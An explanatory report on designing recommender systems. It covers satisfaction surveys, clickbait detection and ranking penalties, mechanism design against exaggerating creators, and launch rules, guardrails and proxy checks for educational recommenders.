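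People seem to know things about their own taste that a platform's data don't contain. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied members of the film site MovieLens who had guessed how they would rate films they hadn't seen. The guesses correlated at 0.69 with the members' later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and up to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. But the trained recommenders were about as good as the members at ordering one person's films, which is most of what a ranker has to do. The study covers only 551 guesses, because few people later rated the film, and members ignored 98.8% of the site's 3 million prompts. Asking people in advance would also be a poor defence against clickbait, because a misleading title distorts their guesses.

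Answers also depend on the wording. Participants in the workshop often got different results from "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Asking whether a video was "worth your time" sets a low bar, so the answers don't separate fairly good videos from very good ones. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding". By 2021, YouTube was counting only the time people spent on videos they rated four or five stars, which it called "valued watchtime".

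An easy question can still help remove the worst content. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. A more basic problem on TikTok is that some people tap an answer at random to get rid of the question. Yu and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

### Buttons that few people press

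User controls, such as "not interested" or "see less like this", also let people state a preference directly. They are always available, but they only capture the preferences of people who choose to use them. Facebook added a "Not Interested" button to Reels in October 2025, according to Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). Meta told Social Media Today that pressing "Show More" or "Show Less" temporarily raises or lowers the ranking score of that reel and similar ones.

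On most platforms represented at the workshop, at most a few percent of people used any control other than following accounts. Defaults matter far more than optional controls. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

Rare signals can still be informative. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it used light negative feedback, such as closing a post, to predict dislikes, its "worth your time" survey measure rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Groups of users can abuse such controls by reporting posts they want to suppress, so some platforms limit how much reports count.

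### Whether survey-based ranking still optimises engagement

Survey answers reveal dissatisfaction that click data doesn't show. In a week of data from a short-video platform in 2023, Zhang and colleagues counted 17,854 negative answers and 44,172 positive ones, so 29% were negative. They name misleading titles and thumbnails among the reasons people click on videos they don't want. A ranker that predicts survey answers well should show fewer such videos.

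Companies choose and judge their surveys largely by retention. Yu and colleagues justify TikTok's satisfaction survey partly by noting that it correlates strongly with daily active users. Meta measures the success of its interest model by retention, and Bakhshi and colleagues designed their survey question to predict retention. Zhang and colleagues describe the primary goal of real-world recommenders as increasing clicks. Former Facebook employees say that the company chose the survey wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A company can test different wordings until the answers to one support what it already wanted to do.

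These systems therefore still optimise use of the app, though over a longer period than a ranker that counts clicks. This is an improvement where disappointed people leave, but it fails in the case that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, where people keep watching against their own wishes. Someone who can't stop watching celebrity gossip could truthfully answer that they are "very likely" to return for more and that the video was "barely" worth their time. A company that keeps whichever question best predicts next-day visits would keep the question about returning and drop the one about whether the video was worth their time.

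Next-day visits measure only short-term use. Answers to "Worth your time" might predict who will still be using the app in two years, which would give a company that cared about long-term use a reason to keep the question. The studies by TikTok, Meta and Kuaishou don't show whether the companies put satisfaction or return visits first, because none describes a launch that made people more satisfied but less likely to return.

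It is also unclear whether better answers about single videos mean a better experience overall. Surveys about the whole service rarely detect any effect from a change in ranking. After Facebook's large 2018 change to its feed, the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. The audit of Twitter also found that ranking by what people say they want can have side effects, such as showing them fewer posts from their political opponents.

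### What learners can and can't judge

Satisfaction surveys are a weaker remedy where the goal is learning, because learners can feel that they learned more from a lesson that taught them less, as the physics experiment showed. Even if a platform got an answer from every learner and predicted their next answers perfectly, its recommender would still favour lessons that feel effective over lessons that teach more.

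The question about returning also shares a flaw with retention, in that both can penalise content that meets a user's need. If a video teaches a learner why gallium melts at 30 °C, the learner no longer needs "more posts like this", so an honest answer would count against the video.

People seem to judge useful videos differently from entertaining ones. Bakhshi and colleagues found that for subjects such as learning, motivation and DIY, the intention to return correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with matching interests (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with matching interests (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51). An educational service should therefore prefer "worth your time" to a question about interests, but the answer still depends on the learner's own impression of what was useful.

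Small learning apps would also struggle to collect enough answers. At Kuaishou's rate, a million lesson views would yield fewer than 100. The apps could ask more often, and would do best to ask about things learners can judge for themselves, such as whether they could follow the explanation or whether the lesson matched its title.

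## Detecting clickbait and ranking it lower

Surveys reach only a small share of viewers, and only after they have seen the item. A clickbait detector can score every item, sometimes before anyone has seen it, and the platform can then rank likely clickbait lower. Detectors use the wording of the title, whether the title or thumbnail matches the content, or what people do after they click.

### Three ways to detect clickbait

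The easiest thing to check is a headline's wording. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* lists common cues, such as "this" or "here" for something the headline doesn't name, words like "shocking", and direct address to the reader. Early detectors counted such cues, while newer ones learn from labelled headlines. *ClickGuard* (Michaluk, Kubita and Urban, 2026) combined the two approaches and reached an F1 score of 91%, where F1 is an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are. General-purpose language models don't always beat smaller models trained for the job, and the smaller models did better in *What Makes You CLIC* (2025), a study of Croatian headlines.

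A detector that reads only titles can't check whether the content matches them. On YouTube, viewers' expectations also often come from the thumbnail. In *Separating Clicks from Baits*, Naveed, Pervez and colleagues (2026) collected 2,843 videos from eight countries, about half of them with misleading thumbnails, and found that deceptive titles were rare. They gave language models each video's thumbnail, subtitles and a written description of its content, and asked whether the thumbnail was misleading. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 93.8% of the time when the prompt also included two similar examples. It dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

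The test was easier than real moderation because the researchers left out videos their two annotators disagreed on. Misleading thumbnails were also far more common in the sample than they probably are among all uploads. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 uploads have one. A detector that catches 94% of these and clears 93% of the others would flag 47 videos with misleading thumbnails and about 67 without.

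The task seems much harder in practice, judging by results from TikTok. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the company's clickbait guidelines into 12 smaller rules and had a language model check each video against them. The model could look up 40 past decisions, reread unclear rules and zoom in on parts of a frame. Combined with a classifier trained on human labels, it reached an F1 score of 74.6%, compared with 60.5% for GPT-5 without examples. The combined system's accuracy, precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 22% of the videos that were not clickbait. TikTok therefore still uses human annotators for some of the work, although the system has cut their labour on clickbait by 52%.

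Readers' behaviour is a third kind of evidence. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes research on Japan's most popular news app, where low-quality articles often had high click rates but readers were less likely to finish them. When the app recommended only high-quality articles to some users, their click rate rose. However, a reader who leaves quickly may have found the answer, as with the headline about Argentina's dollar rate. Designers also can't use this evidence to detect clickbait until people have clicked on it.

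### Detectors for pace and quality

Other detectors assess how a video is made. Christensen, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *A machine learning model to automatically identify fast-paced online videos for children*, describe one from the research organisation SRI. The software measures how much the picture moves from frame to frame, and a small neural network learns from human coders' labels which patterns of movement are fast or slow. The researchers trained and tested it on 415 YouTube videos that children under three had watched.

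When the model labelled a video fast, the coders agreed 85% of the time, but a program that labelled every video fast would have been right about 72% of the time, because that was the share of fast videos in the training set. The result for slow videos is stronger, with coders agreeing 83% of the time compared with 27% by chance, but each round of testing probably included only about 30 slow videos. The model doesn't detect cuts between scenes, and Christensen and colleagues don't report how many fast videos it missed.

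Several experiments with television programmes found that fast pacing harmed children's attention or self-control, but a 1977 experiment with *Sesame Street* found no effect of pace alone. According to Christensen and colleagues, nobody has yet tested the effects of pace in online videos. The detector is therefore more useful for research, or for giving parents a choice, than for ranking fast videos lower.

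Language models can also rate quality more broadly. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) had 27 editors from European public broadcasters rate 30 news articles on four criteria, including depth of analysis and attention to under-reported communities. The editors' average ratings showed promising agreement with those of eight language models. But the editors' scores for the same article were typically spread over about two points on a five-point scale, so a model can match their average and still disagree with many of them.

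*VLM as Policy* (2025) reports that a model for detecting harmful videos cut user reports by 20% at Kuaishou, and that using it in recommendations increased daily active users. This is encouraging evidence for automated quality ratings, but it concerns harmful content in general, not clickbait.

### How a penalty changes the ranking

Once an item has a clickbait score, the value function can use it to reduce the item's ranking score. Blahut, Koupil and colleagues, in *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System*, a 2025 study, describe how the Czech internet company Seznam did this in a feed of news, videos and podcasts. A language model gives each title a clickbait score c between 0 and 1, and the recommender multiplies the item's ranking score by

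f(c) = (1 − w) + w / (1 + (d/(1 − d))^(1 − 2(c − h)/(l − h)))

Here w is the largest possible penalty, h and l mark roughly where the penalty starts and where it nearly reaches its maximum, and d controls how sharply it rises. Seznam used w = 0.6, h = 0.1, l = 0.5 and d = 0.03, so every item keeps at least 40% of its ranking score. An item with a clickbait score of 0.1 keeps 98%, one at 0.3 keeps 70%, and one at 0.5 keeps 42%.

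To show the effect, the table extends the gallium example with a third video, which has a lively but accurate title, and assigns each video an invented clickbait score. The original ranking scores use the heavy weight on clicks.

| Video | Original score | Clickbait score | Share kept | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You won't believe what this metal does in your hand" | 2.4 | 0.9 | 40% | 0.96 |
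| "This metal melts in your hand" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 98% | 1.96 |
| "Why gallium melts at 30 °C" | 1.6 | 0.05 | 99% | 1.59 |

The penalty moves the teasing video from first place to last and puts the lively one first. But the lively video's title, "This metal melts in your hand", contains "this" and "your", two of the cues that detectors use. If the detector gave it a clickbait score of 0.5, its ranking score would fall to 0.84 and it would come last, below the real clickbait. If 10,000 people see the video in first place and 2,000 see the one in third, an honest creator would lose 80% of the audience through this mistake.

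A smaller penalty would protect that creator but do less to demote clickbait. With w = 0.2, the misjudged video would still come second, at 1.61, but the teasing one would stay first, at 1.92. A platform could instead have people review borderline cases or suggest a better title to the creator. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) treats clickbait as a matter of degree and cites evidence that headlines can be too explicit as well as too vague to engage readers.

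### Four methods tested at Seznam

Seznam compared this penalty with three methods that change the prediction model itself:

- The "shallow tower" is a small side branch of the model that receives the clickbait score during training. It learns how much clickbait contributes to clicks, and engineers set its input to zero when the model ranks items.
- The auxiliary task adds a second training goal, which pushes predicted click rates down for clickbait and up for other items.
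- Reinforcement learning applies the same goal to articles sampled from the whole catalogue, including ones that few people have seen. A penalty stops the model from moving too far from the original.

The auxiliary task uses the quantity log((1 − c)/c) × (2 × predicted click rate − 1). For a title with c = 0.9, this quantity rises as the predicted click rate falls, so the model should maximise it. But the paper calls it a loss, which a model would minimise. The sign is probably a misprint, since the method did reduce clickbait.

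Blahut and colleagues tested all four methods on randomly chosen users.

| Method | Heavy clickbait shown | Clicks | Time spent on items | Immediate exits per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the ranking score | −77.9% | −2.9% | −1.5% | −3.3% |
| Shallow tower | −12.1% | −0.6% | +0.8% | −0.3% |
| Auxiliary task | −81.4% | −14.7% | +2.2% | −13.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | −43.5% | −14.6% | −3.2% | −6.1% |

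Blahut and colleagues prefer the simple penalty because it removed most heavy clickbait while reducing clicks only slightly. It is also easy to adjust and works with any model. But a service that prioritises reading over clicking might choose the auxiliary task, because users clicked much less with it but spent about 20% more time per click.

Seznam used the same classifier to penalise clickbait and to measure how much remained. If the classifier mistakes lively titles for clickbait, removing them would count as a success. The fall in immediate exits is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the classifier. The paper gives no test lengths, margins of error or retention figures, so it can't show whether accepting fewer clicks would eventually benefit Seznam, as it seems to have benefited Facebook and YouTube in their long tests.

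### An algorithm that drops creators who exaggerate

*Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm meant to stop creators from exaggerating, whereas a penalty on titles acts after they have made clickbait. The algorithm builds on the multi-armed bandit, a standard model in which a program repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results.

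In their version, each option is a creator whose item has a fixed average value μ to people who click on it. The platform announces its algorithm, and each creator then chooses a click rate s, for instance by writing a more or less exaggerated title. Creators want as many clicks as possible. The platform wants clicks too, but also wants the click rate to match the item's value. One formula for what it gains per recommendation is

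u = sμ − λ(s − μ)²

where λ sets the cost of a mismatch. The best click rate for the platform is then μ × (1 + 1/(2λ)). With λ = 5, this is 1.1μ, so a title may be slightly more attractive than the item deserves.

Even a platform that knew every item's true value would fail if it simply recommended the best one. The winning creator would have no reason to hold back and would push the click rate to 1. For an item worth 0.8, that cuts the platform's gain from 0.67 to 0.60 per recommendation. (The paper puts the loss at 0.1 or more, but its formula gives 0.07.)

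The proposed algorithm, UCB-S, adds a threat:

1. It recommends the creator whose item could plausibly have the highest value, given the results so far.
2. It records whether the user clicks and, if so, how valuable the item turned out to be.
3. It calculates a margin of error for the creator's click rate and for the item's value.
4. If the click rate is clearly wrong for any plausible value, it drops the creator for good. If it has dropped everybody, it recommends at random.

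Small exaggerations can last a long time before the algorithm drops the creator. Suppose there are 50,000 rounds, λ is 5 and an item is worth 0.6, so its click rate should be 0.66. If the results match the true averages, the algorithm would drop a creator with a click rate of 1 after about 830 showings, but would need nearly 14,000 to drop one with a click rate of 0.75.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the best creators stay close to the desired click rate whenever no creator can gain by being the only one to change strategy. With K creators and T rounds, the platform's total loss grows no faster than √(KT log T), so the average loss per recommendation shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Creators with weaker items exaggerate more because they expect few recommendations and so have less to lose.

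The proof assumes that the platform's gain and its preferred click rate change smoothly, that this click rate is never close to zero, and that the platform prefers items of higher value when they have their preferred click rates. It also assumes that creators choose their click rate only once. The researchers relaxed this last assumption in a simulation where four creators adjusted their click rates after every 50,000 rounds. UCB-S did worse than a standard algorithm at first, because it dropped exaggerating creators and fell back on random recommendations, but it did much better once the creators had adapted.

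Real creators can change a title within hours, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the threat of being dropped works when creators adapt during a run. A dropped creator could also open a new account. The rule also penalises modest creators, because it drops anyone whose click rate is clearly too low. And if the platform measured value by watch time, it could rate a padded video as a good one.

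### X removes pay

Platforms can also stop paying for bait. In July 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced that anyone who asked for engagement three or more times, for example by posting "I'll follow everyone who replies", would lose their place in X's creator revenue-sharing scheme. According to Social Media Today, Bier said that Grok, X's AI model, had become better at finding such posts, and that X would also consider suspending the accounts. X gave no error rate for Grok. Earlier that year, X had planned to permanently cut pay for accounts that habitually put "BREAKING" on every post, according to MediaPost's *X Prioritizes Original Content By Cutting Aggregator Payouts*.

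Demoting a post immediately reduces how many people see it, whether or not its creator earns money from X. An account that loses its pay can still appear as high in the feed as before, and X's formula still ranks posts higher if they are likely to get replies, so viewers benefit only if the creator stops posting bait. However, a mistaken pay cut doesn't reduce anyone's reach, and a successful one reduces the amount of bait in the candidate pool.

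X closed the revenue-sharing scheme in September 2026. Its replacement pays for views by subscribers and bars misleading content and repeated requests for engagement, according to X's *Original Content Rewards Program*. *One of X’s most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned* (Roytburg, 2026) profiles Robby Lefkowitz, who made nearly $80,000 from X with provocative posts about dating. He admits making up a story to go with a stranger's photo, yet X approved him for the new programme on its first day. He also earns money from advertisers and coaching, so he would still have a reason to provoke people without X's payments.

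### How creators evade detection

Creators can evade a detector that relies on wording by changing a few words. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* notes that some also add harmless text or images to disguise clickbait. Language models make evasion easier. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) describes models that predict which of two headlines will get more clicks, and warns that people could use them to optimise clickbait. A publisher with such a model and a copy of the detector could search for the most clickable title that the detector doesn't flag.

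Behavioural detectors have a different weakness, since a creator can keep viewers from leaving quickly by putting the answer at the end. Checking whether the thumbnail matches the video is probably the hardest method to evade, because the surest way to pass is to deliver what the thumbnail promises. But the models in Naveed and colleagues' study struggled when a thumbnail advertised a full film and the video was only a slideshow.

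Platforms therefore have to keep updating their detectors. In *When Rules Fall Short* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), TikTok describes software that finds videos with problems its rules don't yet cover, groups similar ones and drafts new rules. Seznam, by contrast, used the same classifier throughout its tests, so publishers who learned to get around it could erode the gains. The strength of the penalty matters too. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, making gaming slightly harder can lower quality, but creators stop gaming when it is harder than real improvement.

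### Whether platforms should judge quality

Some people object that platforms should not decide what is good for adults who can choose for themselves. The evidence on detectors partly supports this objection. Experienced editors disagree about quality, and classifiers make more mistakes on content from some countries than from others. When given no examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more than 93% accurate on thumbnails from some countries but only about 80% accurate on those from Italy, Brazil and Pakistan. Companies can also apply their standards arbitrarily. According to Social Media Today, X dropped a plan to stop paying people for posts about other countries' politics after several of Elon Musk's favourite users complained.

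The usual reply is that ranking by clicks is also a judgement, because whoever sets the weight on clicks favours some creators over others. Even a chronological feed favours people who post often. No ranking is neutral, so a platform can't avoid responsibility by leaving quality out of the formula.

But that reply doesn't justify every quality score. The case is strongest for penalties on misleading titles and thumbnails, because the platform only has to compare what the creator promised with what the creator delivered, without deciding whether, say, celebrity gossip is worth watching. Applying TikTok's category of "poor-quality content", which includes videos that offer "little to no viewer value", is much closer to a judgement of taste.

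A platform can also warn people about clickbait and let them decide whether to click. The browser extension by Michaluk and colleagues flags likely clickbait and offers a summary of the article in one or two sentences, so readers can learn what the headline left out before they click. But a warning doesn't change the ranking, so it helps only readers who notice it, and clickbait still takes up space that could go to better items.

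## Metrics and content pools for educational recommenders

Designers of an educational app can define quality more easily than designers of an entertainment platform, because the app is meant to teach. They still have to build that goal into the recommender, which they can do by judging it on what people learn and by limiting the items it can choose from.

### From a teaching purpose to test questions

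Suppose a company makes an app meant to help eight-year-olds read better. Engineers can't program a recommender to aim for that directly, so the company first has to decide what a better reader can do, for example "read an unfamiliar 150-word story and explain why a character acted as they did". A teacher could check that in a few minutes.

For OBER, Askarbekuly and colleagues recommend starting with the app's broadest goal and having an expert divide it into narrower outcomes, using an existing classification where possible. Each outcome then needs items that teach it and at least one that tests it. The reading app's first attempt might look like this:

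| Outcome | Items that teach it | Items that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why a character acted | 60 | 15 |
| Work out a new word from its context | 40 | 0 |
| Tell fact from opinion | 0 | 10 |

The table shows two gaps. If engineers rewarded the recommender for mastery, it would receive no reward for teaching children to work out new words, however good the 40 lessons on that skill are. It could also test children on the difference between fact and opinion without ever teaching it. The company should fill both gaps before it lets software optimise anything.

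Askarbekuly and colleagues suggest that designers could give priority outcomes more weight in the total. But adding up scores can hide a serious weakness. A child who scores 1, 1 and 0 on the three outcomes gets the same total as one who scores about 0.67 on each.

Some goals, such as a school's aim for children to enjoy reading, don't fit this method well. Askarbekuly and Luković accept that such outcomes are open-ended and suggest letting learners set these goals themselves and record their progress. The reading app could ask children whether they enjoyed a story, but it shouldn't add the answers to a mastery score.

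### Main, supporting and guardrail metrics

The app's main metric should measure learning outcomes, such as children's scores on unfamiliar stories four weeks after the lessons. Designers can easily mistake a measure of activity for a measure of learning. For example, one of the 28 systems that Askarbekuly and Luković reviewed counted a concept as mastered once a learner had interacted with enough other learners.

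Satisfaction is not a safe substitute either. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 100 responses from conversations between students and ChatGPT and found no significant correlation between students' satisfaction and any of its teaching-related measures, including whether students were exploring ideas or just seeking answers. The measures describe how students used the chatbot, not what they learned, but the result suggests that students can be equally happy with very different kinds of help.

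Engagement is still useful as a supporting metric because it helps explain test results. If neither sessions nor scores change, children may not have opened the recommended stories. If sessions rise but scores don't, children opened more stories without learning more from them. Askarbekuly and Luković suggest tracking progress through a course instead of return visits, so that finishing the course would count as a success.

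A team should not convert engagement into learning at a fixed rate. In a trial of an AI tutor for science GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at about 16, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found that each extra question a student answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test. The paper warns that this figure doesn't establish cause and effect. Keener students probably answer more questions and also study more elsewhere, so 50 more questions would not necessarily add nine marks.

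Guardrail metrics protect what the main metric could miss. The reading app might use these rules.

| Role | Measure | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main metric | Delayed test score, all children | Whole 95% interval above −1% |
| Guardrail | Delayed test score, weakest quarter of readers | Whole 95% interval above −3% |
| Guardrail | Share of children who stop using the app | Rise of no more than 2 percentage points |
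| Supporting | Sessions, stories finished | No pass mark |

The limit for the weakest readers is looser because a result based on a quarter of the children has about twice the margin of error. The team should keep the list of guardrails short, because with ten independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change would set off at least one alarm 40% of the time.

Entertainment companies already set limits like these in advance. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes a test of a video recommender with thresholds of 5% for videos per session and 1% for total viewing time, which was a guardrail. Videos per session rose by 9.26% and viewing time fell by only 0.03%, so the new model met both thresholds. But all the test's metrics measured viewing or reactions such as likes. A learning app that used the same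 metrics could approve a recommender without finding out whether anyone had learned anything.

### Fixing the launch rule before the test

A team that chooses its decision rule after seeing the results can often justify either decision. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) compared three versions of a tutoring system, with data on about 80 students. One version had the highest average score after adjusting for a pretest, but the differences among the three were not significant (p = 0.084). The same version beat the other two combined on students' gains relative to their starting scores (p = 0.027). That test looked for a difference in one direction only, and a two-sided version would have given about 0.053. The paper says its one-sided comparisons were planned, but a team choosing among these tests afterwards could have reported either success or failure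 from the same data.

Suppose a new recommender for the reading app raises sessions by 8% but lowers delayed test scores by 3%, with a 95% interval from −5% to −1%. If children with the old recommender average 60 out of 100, the estimated loss is 1.8 points, and the true loss is probably between 0.6 and 3 points. The team had agreed to accept a loss only if the whole interval lay above −1%. Even the upper end of this interval is only −1%, so the team rejects the new recommender.

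An 8% increase in sessions does not make up for slightly lower reading scores, because the children took the test after those extra sessions, so the scores already reflect their effect. The extra sessions could still improve reading later if they kept children using the app for longer, but the team would need a later test to find out.

If the interval instead ran from −4% to +1%, the result would not satisfy the rule, which requires evidence that any loss is small, because the interval includes a loss of 4%. A team that looked only for significant harm might still launch, since the interval also includes zero. Medical researchers use the rule's logic in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at worst slightly less effective than the old one.

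| 95% interval for the change in delayed scores | Decision |
|---|---|
| −5% to −1% | Reject |
| −4% to +1% | Keep the old recommender, then run a larger test or drop the idea |
| −0.8% to +1.2% | Launch if the guardrails hold and the change brings another benefit |
| +0.5% to +2.5% | Launch if the guardrails hold |

In the uncertain case, the best estimate is a loss of 1.5%, which exceeds the limit, so the team could reasonably drop the idea. A larger test might be expensive, because even if the new recommender made no difference to scores, the team would need about 13 times as many children to have an 80% chance of passing. If the team adjusted for each child's score on a test at the start, and those scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the delayed scores, about five times the original number of children would be enough.

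The team should also decide in advance how many children the new test will include. If it keeps adding children and checking until the interval clears the limit, each check is another opportunity to pass by chance. Some statistical methods allow repeated checks, but the team has to choose one before the test starts.

The 1% limit is a judgement, which is easier to make when the loss is expressed as time. If scores normally rise by 10% over a 20-week term, a 1% loss equals about two weeks of progress. Permitted losses can also add up. Ten launches that each lowered scores by 1% would lower them by almost 10%, so the recommender would have drifted even though every launch passed its test. To prevent this, the company could keep a holdout group on the original recommender and compare its delayed scores with everyone else's once a year.

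### Higher scores without more learning

Learning metrics are harder to inflate than clicks, but a recommender can still raise them without teaching anyone more.

The simplest way to raise quiz results is to recommend easier quizzes, or to repeat quizzes if only the best result counts, as in OBER. Difficulty has a large effect on results. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* used practice logs for an English exam to predict whether learners would get their next question right. A model that used each learner's history did only modestly better than a baseline that used just the difficulty of each exam section.

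Staff should choose the test items or draw them at random from a bank, and the recommender should not influence which ones a child gets. Children using the old recommender and those using the new one should get equally hard tests at the same time, and only their first attempts should count.

A recommender can also raise test scores by teaching only the words on the test. Suppose the reading app aims to teach 400 common words and always tests the same 20. A child who knows half of the 400 will get about 10 of the 20 right. If the recommender then picks stories containing the other 10 and the child learns them, the score doubles to 100%, although the child now knows only 210 of the 400 words. Drawing a new sample of words for each test would prevent this, provided that neither the recommender nor the people who tune it have access to the test words in advance.

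If the app recommends a lesson just before a quiz on the same material, children can pass from short-term memory. Testing them four weeks later removes most of that advantage. The delay does not solve the problem of narrow teaching, because a child can remember 10 memorised words for a month. The test also needs to include new words.

The average score can also rise because weak learners leave. Suppose 100 children use a new recommender that teaches them nothing extra. Half would score 80 and half 40, for an average of 60. If 30 of the weaker readers find the new stories too hard and quit, the average among the remaining 70 is about 69, a rise of 14%, even though nobody reads any better.

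To avoid this mistake, the team should test every child it assigned to each recommender, including those who quit. If it can't reach some of them, it could use their scores from the start of the trial. The average would then return to 60 if those scores were also 40. This assumes that the scores of the children who left didn't change, so the team should check whether its decision would change under less favourable assumptions.

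Missing learners are a common problem. In the study of English exam practice, only 2,952 of the 5,000 learners had enough late, unaided answers to score their accuracy. The trial of the AI science tutor shows how leaving out light users can mislead. The tutor's estimated benefit grew when the evaluators counted only students who had answered at least 10 questions, and grew further when they raised the minimum to 20 and then 30. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* presents this pattern only as an idea for future trials, because students who answer 30 questions differ from those who stop after five.

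### Getting people to answer for months

Delayed tests only work if people take them, and POPROX, a news recommendation research project, shows how difficult it can be to get people to do so. Funded by the US National Science Foundation, POPROX has sent subscribers a personalised newsletter of Associated Press articles since January 2025. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*.

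POPROX sends subscribers a survey every week. In each five-week cycle, four surveys cover people's experience of the newsletter and one covers personal characteristics. To keep the surveys short, POPROX asks a single question about each idea, taken from an established questionnaire. Researchers can compare answers from before, during and after an experiment. The surveys also reach people who read the headlines without clicking, whose opinions would not show up in click data.

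Very few people answered, even though the surveys were short. Subscribers are unpaid volunteers, and Higley and colleagues were considering whether to offer an incentive.

The reading app could adopt the rotating schedule by testing one outcome each week, so that no child faces a long exam. The response rate will probably be low if the app relies on volunteers at home, and the children who respond may be the keenest. Teachers could solve much of this problem by giving the questions in class.

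The right delay is also uncertain. Higley and colleagues found little or no published research on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect people's experience, or how long the effect lasts. They searched for research on experience, not learning, but the reading app faces the same problem, and its four-week delay is partly a guess. Testing some children after four weeks and others after twelve would show whether the choice of delay matters.

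### Checking an early proxy with PROXIMA

Waiting weeks for every result is slow, so a team will want an early proxy, such as a quiz on the day of the lesson. It can check the proxy against past experiments in which it measured both the early result and the later one. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes scoring a proxy on three measures:

- Correlation (ρ) is high if the changes that moved the proxy most also moved the later goal most. The formula rescales it to run from 0 to 1, as C = (ρ + 1)/2.
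- Directional accuracy (DA) is the share of experiments in which the proxy and the later goal moved in the same direction.
- Fragility (FR) is the share of user groups, counted across all experiments, in which the proxy moved in the opposite direction to the overall long-term result.

The reliability score combines them:

R = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × DA + 0.2 × (1 − FR)

An invented record of four past changes to the reading app shows why correlation alone is not enough.

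| Past change | Same-day quiz, points | Delayed test, points |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter stories | +1 | −1.5 |
| More hints | +2 | −0.5 |
| Guided questions | +3 | +0.5 |
| Spaced review | +4 | +1.5 |

The correlation is perfect, so C is 1. But directional accuracy is only 0.5, because all four changes raised quiz scores and only two raised delayed scores. A team that launched every change that raised quiz scores would be wrong half the time. The quiz could still be a useful proxy if the team required a gain of more than 2.5 points. If spaced review had lowered quiz scores among beginners, beginners would count as a fragile group in that experiment, and the team would know to check their results separately.

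Amudala tried the method on 80 simulated experiments, using data from an advertising trial and a short-video app. The best proxies, such as early session starts, scored 0.80 on the advertising data and 0.62 on the video data. In 79 of the 80 experiments, decisions based on these proxies matched those of someone who knew the long-term result.

That record is less impressive than it sounds, because the long-term result was positive in 79 of the 80 experiments. A team that launched everything without looking at any data would have done equally well. All 50 advertising experiments were random slices of the same trial, and all 30 video experiments compared personalised recommendations with random ones. These experiments can't show whether PROXIMA would detect a proxy that rises while the goal falls, which is the danger with clickbait. Amudala acknowledges that simulated experiments lack the variety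 of real ones.

The combined score can also hide important differences. On the video data, early watch time and early session starts both scored 0.62, but watch time had a directional accuracy of only 0.83. It pointed the wrong way in 5 of 30 experiments, compared with 1 for session starts. (The paper reports 97% agreement for both, but its own counts of launches and errors for watch time imply 83%.) Because correlation makes up 60% of the score, watch time's slightly higher correlation offset four more wrong decisions. Teams would do better to check the three measures separately.

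Fragility also needs careful interpretation, because PROXIMA compares each group's early result with the long-term result for everyone, not with that group's own long-term result. If a change lowered both quiz scores and delayed scores among beginners but helped everyone else, the quiz scores would have correctly predicted the effect on beginners, yet PROXIMA would still classify beginners as fragile. Amudala considers fragility below 70% acceptable when directional accuracy is high. That seems lenient, since a proxy that moved at random in each group would have a fragility of about 50%.

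Amudala also cites stronger evidence on proxies from Netflix, where researchers used data from the first 14 days of 200 real tests to predict results at 63 days. The predictions were 95% consistent with the later results, but only 79% of the launches recommended on that basis turned out to be right, so even a well-tested proxy can lead to mistaken launches.

A proxy that predicts return visits may not predict mastery. In the study of English exam practice, early study habits predicted persistence but not accuracy. The reading app should therefore check its proxy against delayed test scores, and repeat the check regularly, because a measure can become unreliable once people try to raise it.

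### Limiting what the recommender may choose

Good metrics reveal a bad recommendation only after learners have seen it. Restricting the candidate pool prevents some bad recommendations altogether. The reading app could narrow its pool in three steps before any ranking takes place:

1. Experts review 2,000 stories and approve 1,200 for accuracy and teaching value.
2. Software keeps the 150 that teach something this child is ready for, according to the outcomes the child has mastered.
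3. The child's teacher removes 10 that the class has already read or that don't suit the child.

The recommender then ranks the remaining 140. Using predicted engagement for this is much less risky because expert review can remove the compelling but low-value items that make engagement a poor target.

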